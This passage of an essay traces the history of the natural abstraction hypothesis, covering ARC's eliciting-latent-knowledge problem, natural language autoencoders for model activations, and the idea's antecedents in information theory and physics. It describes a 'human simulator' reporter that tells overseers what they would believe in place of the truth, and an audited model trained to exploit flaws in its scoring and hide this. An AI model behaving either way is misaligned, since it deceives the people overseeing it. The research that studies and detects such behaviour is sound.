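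The fifth step is the weakest, as his odds suggest. The data have to be good enough to point towards human values, yet too noisy for the network to learn exactly how people produced them. Wentworth acknowledged that there might be no data that meet both conditions. A reader added that a good model of the world would also contain concepts for what various groups of people say about values. Data based on what people say would fit those concepts better than they would fit the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

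He still found the idea attractive, because if it worked, the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, and errors would be less likely to grow as the AI designed its successors. But nobody would have a reliable way to tell whether it had worked.

### Translating the model or predicting the answer

The reader's objection became a central difficulty for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the picture still looks fine. If the predictor predicts that picture correctly, it presumably contains information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting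 that information out.

An obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports its location, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the truth. If people make a few mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

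One of their examples puts numbers on the difference. Suppose the AI repeatedly accesses one part of the computer's memory, which looks harmless to a person but is really the first step in hacking the camera. The predictor gives a 49% chance that the camera will be hacked and a 1% chance that the diamond will really be saved from a robber. A person considers each unlikely, at 1%. The video shows a diamond about half the time, and since the person finds both explanations equally plausible, the human simulator divides these cases equally between them:

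| Outcome after the memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Camera hacked | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Diamond visibly gone | about 50% | about 50% |

The simulator's answers look reasonable in any single case. Across many cases, they show a strange pattern in which hacking and real safety almost never occur together. People could penalise reporters for this pattern, but a more sophisticated reporter could adjust its answers to remove it.

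Christiano and colleagues tried several other ways to favour the translator and found a counterexample to each. One was to prefer simpler reporters, since a translator needs to locate only a few concepts while a simulator needs a model of a whole person. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor's model grows, and the simulator doesn't. In their Game of Life example, people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and have a rough theory of objects that drift or flicker, while the predictor tracks every cell. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so if the objects are large enough, the translator is more complicated than the people's entire theory. Preferring faster reporters can fail for a similar reason.

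Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's final picture, because a translator can answer as soon as the diamond's fate is settled. This fails if a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, because what the viewer will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can pass this test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

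People could also try to understand more by adopting whatever model of the world predicts best and using it to answer the questions. In the worst case, nothing in that model corresponds to a diamond, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. They consider the pointers problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification, although their own version is narrower because it covers only clear-cut questions and leaves aside cases like carbon-14.

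Christiano and colleagues don't claim that all of these counterexamples are likely. They wanted a method that works for any predictor, so one coherent story of how a proposal could fail was enough to reject it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about what predictors are actually like. If most of them represent "diamond" simply, the translator can be short, which greatly weakens the counterexample about complexity. But "what the viewer will believe" is also useful for predicting a world with people in it, and may be represented just as simply, so the reporter could learn the wrong concept even if the hypothesis is true. Even a proof that "diamond" is a natural latent would guarantee only that a translation exists.

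Christiano and colleagues were undecided about the hypothesis. They thought language models might work mostly with human concepts, but might also do some processing that has no short explanation, and might become harder to understand as they surpassed human ability.

### Reading concepts from current models

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a large language model's activations in readable text, using two copies of the model. The first copy receives an activation, the long list of numbers that the model holds at a given word, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reproduction. The pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing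 the average activation scores 0 and perfect reproduction scores 1.

This avoids one cause of the human simulator, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person finds the description convincing. Both copies still start from human language, by practising on summaries of text written by another model. Without this practice, some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

The descriptions pick out things the model uses. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the change back into numbers and added them to the model's activation. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In a harder test, automated auditors investigated a model trained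 to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to hide this. Auditors that could read the descriptions found the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes, and claims that recur at several words, more than single details. They could measure these errors because they had the text. They had no such check on what the model believed, for instance about whether it was being tested, and someone who has only the vault's camera is in much the same position. They could only make a test more or less obvious and confirm that the descriptions changed in the expected direction.

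Activation oracles, which answer specific questions about an activation, are closer to ARC's reporter. They need training examples with known answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by up to about 10%. A question also hints at its answer, so if someone asks whether the model has inferred that a user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without reading it from the activation.

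These results are good evidence that language models contain many concepts that people can name, and that some of these concepts affect what the models do. They are weaker evidence for universality, partly because the models learned mostly from human writing. A description in English can also reveal only what English can express, and the part of the activation that the second copy fails to reproduce could be lost detail or something English has no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, can't be put into words.

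## What was borrowed, what was independent and what was recognised later

Almost all the ideas that resemble the natural abstraction hypothesis are older than it, but that doesn't show that Wentworth used them. The best evidence of which ones he used is what he wrote and said, although he cites few sources and told part of the story only years later.

### From bacteria to a research project

In the 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth traced his interest to bacteria and financial markets. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by tracking whether the sugar around it is becoming more concentrated. It keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain only the amounts of various molecules. Wentworth wanted to know how to get from those equations to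 a goal or a model of the world.

Markets raised a similar problem. Some theorems seem to imply that a trader whom nobody can exploit must act as if maximising some expected utility. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function, but then found a result in economics that a market may not have one. Suppose the traders in a market together go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. They might now swap Apple shares for Google shares at two for one or at one for one, depending on which traders grew rich along the way.

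Both cases led him to ask what separates an agent from its surroundings. No fundamental physical barrier does, so he concluded that the boundary is an abstraction and that he needed to understand abstraction first. He named biology, economics and AI as his main inspirations. He had also read Yudkowsky's essays in college and attended a MIRI summer programme in 2019, the year he published his first post on abstraction. That post uses the language of MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, which fits his account.

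Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?*, posted in December 2019, already contains the phrase "natural abstractions" and calls statistical mechanics a good source of examples, but its main text isn't about minds. Wentworth was mostly interested in causal models at the time, and he published three more posts on causal abstraction that month. The idea that agents with different goals would want the same abstractions appears only in the comments, in a reply to a reader.

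Wentworth developed the claim about minds over the next 16 months. In 2020 he estimated how likely many kinds of predictive system were to represent human values in a simple way, and in April 2021 he made convergence one of the three claims that his new project would test. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the project in its May 2021 grants. The redundant-information claim came in 2022, when he defined redundancy by resampling. Until then he had relied on distance.

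Experiments came more slowly than theory. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth was optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running some soon, but no major ones had appeared by March 2023. He had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, which basically didn't work, and inside an image-generating network, which worked quite well, but had written up neither attempt. Erik Jenner, one of the review's three authors, later had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions less than in 2023. He thought this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and other alignment approaches had attracted attention.

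### How the academic literature came in

People other than Wentworth made most of the connections between the hypothesis and academic research. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner surveyed related work in machine learning, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy, and criticised Wentworth for engaging little with it. They argued that engaging with it more would let him use other fields' evidence and would help readers tell new ideas from new descriptions of old ones. In his reply, Wentworth addressed ten of their points but not this one, though he wrote that academics put more effort into making their work defensible than is probably good for finding the truth.

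Wentworth had already considered partial information decomposition, an older idea, but told the reviewers that it didn't suit his purpose because it deals with small systems. That objection now looks a little odd, since natural latents apply to as few as two variables. The two positions are still compatible, because a measure of redundancy is supposed to give an answer for any set of variables, whereas Wentworth and Lorell accept that many sets have no natural latent.

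The survey also found differences between some of the ideas that resemble each other. Cars are probably natural abstractions, for example, but philosophers disagree about whether anything man-made can be a natural kind.

A physicist who commented on the review pointed out an antecedent it had missed. Quantum Darwinism, a theory Wojciech Zurek and colleagues have developed since the early 2000s, explains why people agree about where a table is even though quantum physics allows much stranger states. Light and air around the table carry many copies of information about its position, so people who intercept different copies reach the same conclusion. The commenter said that explaining this kind of agreement was a large part of Zurek's motivation.

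The 2025 natural-latents paper is the clearest case of a missing connection to earlier work. Wentworth and Lorell cite five works: Quine's article on rival theories, Pearl's textbook on causality, a study of interpretable features in language models, the Platonic representation paper and a blog post about merging models. None is about common information, although the conditions on a natural latent are the ones used by Gács and Körner and by Wyner. Wentworth and Lorell also don't cite Ando and Simon, although one of their examples is a Markov chain with a fast part and a slow part.

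Machine learning researchers were already studying common information by then. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2023), Kleinman, Achille and colleagues generalised the Gács–Körner measure to one that can be estimated from samples. They used it to separate what two variables share from what is unique to each.

A later forum post, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, connected natural latents with the work of the 1970s. It also identified the stochastic form of redundancy as a condition information theorists already knew, called "double Markov". A problem in Imre Csiszár and János Körner's textbook shows that a latent meeting this condition exactly can carry no information about the two variables beyond their Gács–Körner common part.

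Wentworth and Lorell seem more likely to have reinvented the ideas than borrowed them, although five references can't prove that they hadn't read the older work. Wentworth reported only in June 2024 that tiny mixtures can spoil natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* identifies this as essentially the known weakness of the Gács–Körner measure, so someone who knew that literature would have expected the problem from the start.

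### The evidence for each antecedent

In this table, "borrowed" again means that Wentworth names the idea in a text that uses it, and "unproven" means that resemblance is the only evidence for the link.

| Antecedent | Date | Field | Relation | Text that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical mechanics | 19th century | Physics | Borrowed | *What is Abstraction?* |
| Sufficient statistics | 1922 | Statistics | Borrowed | Wentworth's 2021 theorem; AXRP |
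| Common causes | 1956 | Philosophy | Unproven | None |
| Maximum entropy | 1957 | Physics | Borrowed | *Maxent and Abstractions*; AXRP |
| Nearly decomposable systems | 1961 | Economics | Unproven | None |
| Renormalization | 1966 | Physics | Unproven | None |
| Natural kinds | 1969 | Philosophy | Recognised later | *Natural Abstractions* |
| Common information | 1973–75 | Information theory | Recognised later | *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* |
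| Rival theories with the same predictions | 1975 | Philosophy | Borrowed | Wentworth and Lorell |
| Gibbs sampling | 1984 | Statistics | Unclear | Wentworth's 2022 post notes the equivalence |
| Causal states | 1989 | Physics | Recognised later | A reader's comment in 2021 |
| Real patterns | 1991 | Philosophy | Unproven | None |
| Causal interventions | 1990s | Computer science | Borrowed | *What is Abstraction?* |
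| Information bottleneck | 1999 | Information theory | Recognised later | *Natural Abstractions* |
| Quantum Darwinism | 2000s | Physics | Recognised later | A physicist's comment on the 2023 review |
| Clusters of similar things | 2008 | LessWrong essays | Borrowed | AXRP |
| Partial information decomposition | 2010 | Information theory | Considered and rejected | *Natural Abstractions* |
| Ontological crises | 2011 | AI alignment | Recognised later | Kosoy's review of *The Pointers Problem* |
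| Ontology identification | 2015 | AI alignment | Recognised later | *Eliciting latent knowledge* |
| Convergent learning in neural networks | 2015 | Machine learning | Recognised later | *Natural Abstractions* |
| Formal causal abstraction | 2017 | Machine learning | Unproven | None |
| Multi-level world models | 2018 | AI alignment | Borrowed | *What is Abstraction?* |

Most of the borrowed ideas can be found in textbooks or on LessWrong, while many of those that others recognised later come from specialist papers. You would expect this pattern from someone working outside academia. Renormalization is the hardest to classify, because Wentworth's early comparison with phase transitions suggests he may well have known of it.

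An idea that Wentworth borrowed was not necessarily his starting point. *What is Abstraction?* builds the smallest adequate summary out of the probabilities of all the questions one might ask. This is in effect a minimal sufficient statistic, but Wentworth called it a minimal map and never used the statistical term. He may have reached the idea in his own way and connected it with the statistical literature afterwards. There is better evidence that he started from Yudkowsky's clusters, because he had read the essays about ten years before he first mentioned them in 2022.

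### Old results under new names?

Someone could argue that the hypothesis mostly renames known results. Its first definition of a summary is a minimal sufficient statistic, its resampling process is Gibbs sampling, and its exact natural latents for two variables are an object introduced in the 1970s. The first theorem of the 2025 paper has a short proof in ordinary information theory, which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* presents as an exercise. By 2015, machine-learning researchers were already testing whether different networks learn the same features.

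This is a strong case as far as the definitions go. It is weaker for approximate natural latents, as a second forum post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, illustrates. It asks how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be at the same time, and begins with an identity that holds for any latent $\Lambda$ over any two variables:

$$I(\Lambda;Y|X) + I(\Lambda;X|Y) = I(\Lambda;X,Y) - I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|\Lambda)$$

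The left side is the total redundancy error in the stochastic sense, and the last term is the mediation error. For a fixed mediation error, the latent that carries the least information about $X$ and $Y$ therefore has the smallest redundancy error. Sula and Gastpar had already calculated this minimum information for normally distributed variables in work published in 2021. For a correlation of 0.9 and no mediation error, the total redundancy error is at least 0.9 bits, or nearly half a bit for each variable.

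An information theorist could have supplied the hard part of the answer before Wentworth and Lorell wrote their paper. But Sula and Gastpar were trying to minimise the size of a latent and did not ask how closely two observers can share a concept. The older literature makes many questions about natural latents easier to answer, but they are not just old questions reworded.

### Was the combination new?

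The opposing view is that Wentworth's contribution was to join these ideas into one empirical claim about minds. An example from *Natural Abstractions* shows how the physical half of the hypothesis supplies a reason for the half about minds. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs moves, because noise wipes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. The same would be true of most other animals that had to deal with the cat, whatever their goals.

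Earlier work usually had either a mathematical theory or an account of what minds learn, but not both. Gács, Körner and Wyner wrote about random variables and had no theory of what minds learn. Quine thought natural selection had fitted people's sense of similarity to the world, but he had no mathematical account of similarity. Researchers who compared neural networks could measure whether the networks agreed, but they didn't start from a general theory of which features of the world ought to produce agreement.

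Quantum Darwinism is the most serious exception, since it also explains agreement between observers by the number of copies of some information. However, it is about which quantum variables behave classically, and the physicist who raised it noted that those variables needn't interest any mind. It would apply to the position of every pebble on a beach as much as to the beach, so it can't explain why people have a word for the beach but not for each pebble's position.

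Other alignment researchers were also close to the idea. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from extremely different directions and were all working on basically the same problem. Soares had reached the same hope independently. Wentworth may have been the first to state the combined hypothesis, but someone else would probably have done so before long.

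The claim has always been limited to a certain class of minds. The reviewers give Wentworth's working definition of that class as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". This would include brains, which evolved through many small changes, and neural networks, which training adjusts a little at a time. One reader objected that a claim about "most" minds is hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any two minds that disagree as exceptions.

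The combined hypothesis is new in predicting that different minds should agree mainly about redundant information and much less about everything else. Neither half makes this prediction alone, and researchers have barely begun to test it. Finding the same features in two networks doesn't test it unless somebody also measures how redundant those features are in the data.

### When did the research programme begin?

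If the research programme is dated by when its components first appeared, it began long before 2019, with Fisher's sufficient statistics in 1922 or common information in the 1970s. Dating it this way usefully encourages researchers to look for existing theorems before trying to prove new ones. But it would also make Fisher a founder of a programme about minds, though he never discussed minds in that work.

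The work has several possible starting dates, depending on which purpose is counted. Researchers were studying how an agent's goal could refer to things in the world by 2011, when de Blanc wrote about ontological crises, and MIRI made ontology identification part of its agenda in 2015. By this measure, Wentworth brought a new approach to an existing effort. If the purpose is to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same things, the work had begun by 2015, with Li and colleagues. Wentworth's own first purpose, to understand what makes bacteria and markets look like agents, also predates his posts on abstraction.

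It is better to date the programme by the combination of its components than by any one of them, because a research programme is a set of questions that people pursue together, and no single component raises all of this programme's questions. The phrase "natural abstractions" dates from December 2019, but April 2021 is a better date for the programme itself. By then Wentworth had brought together the claims about physical systems and about minds and proposed to test them.
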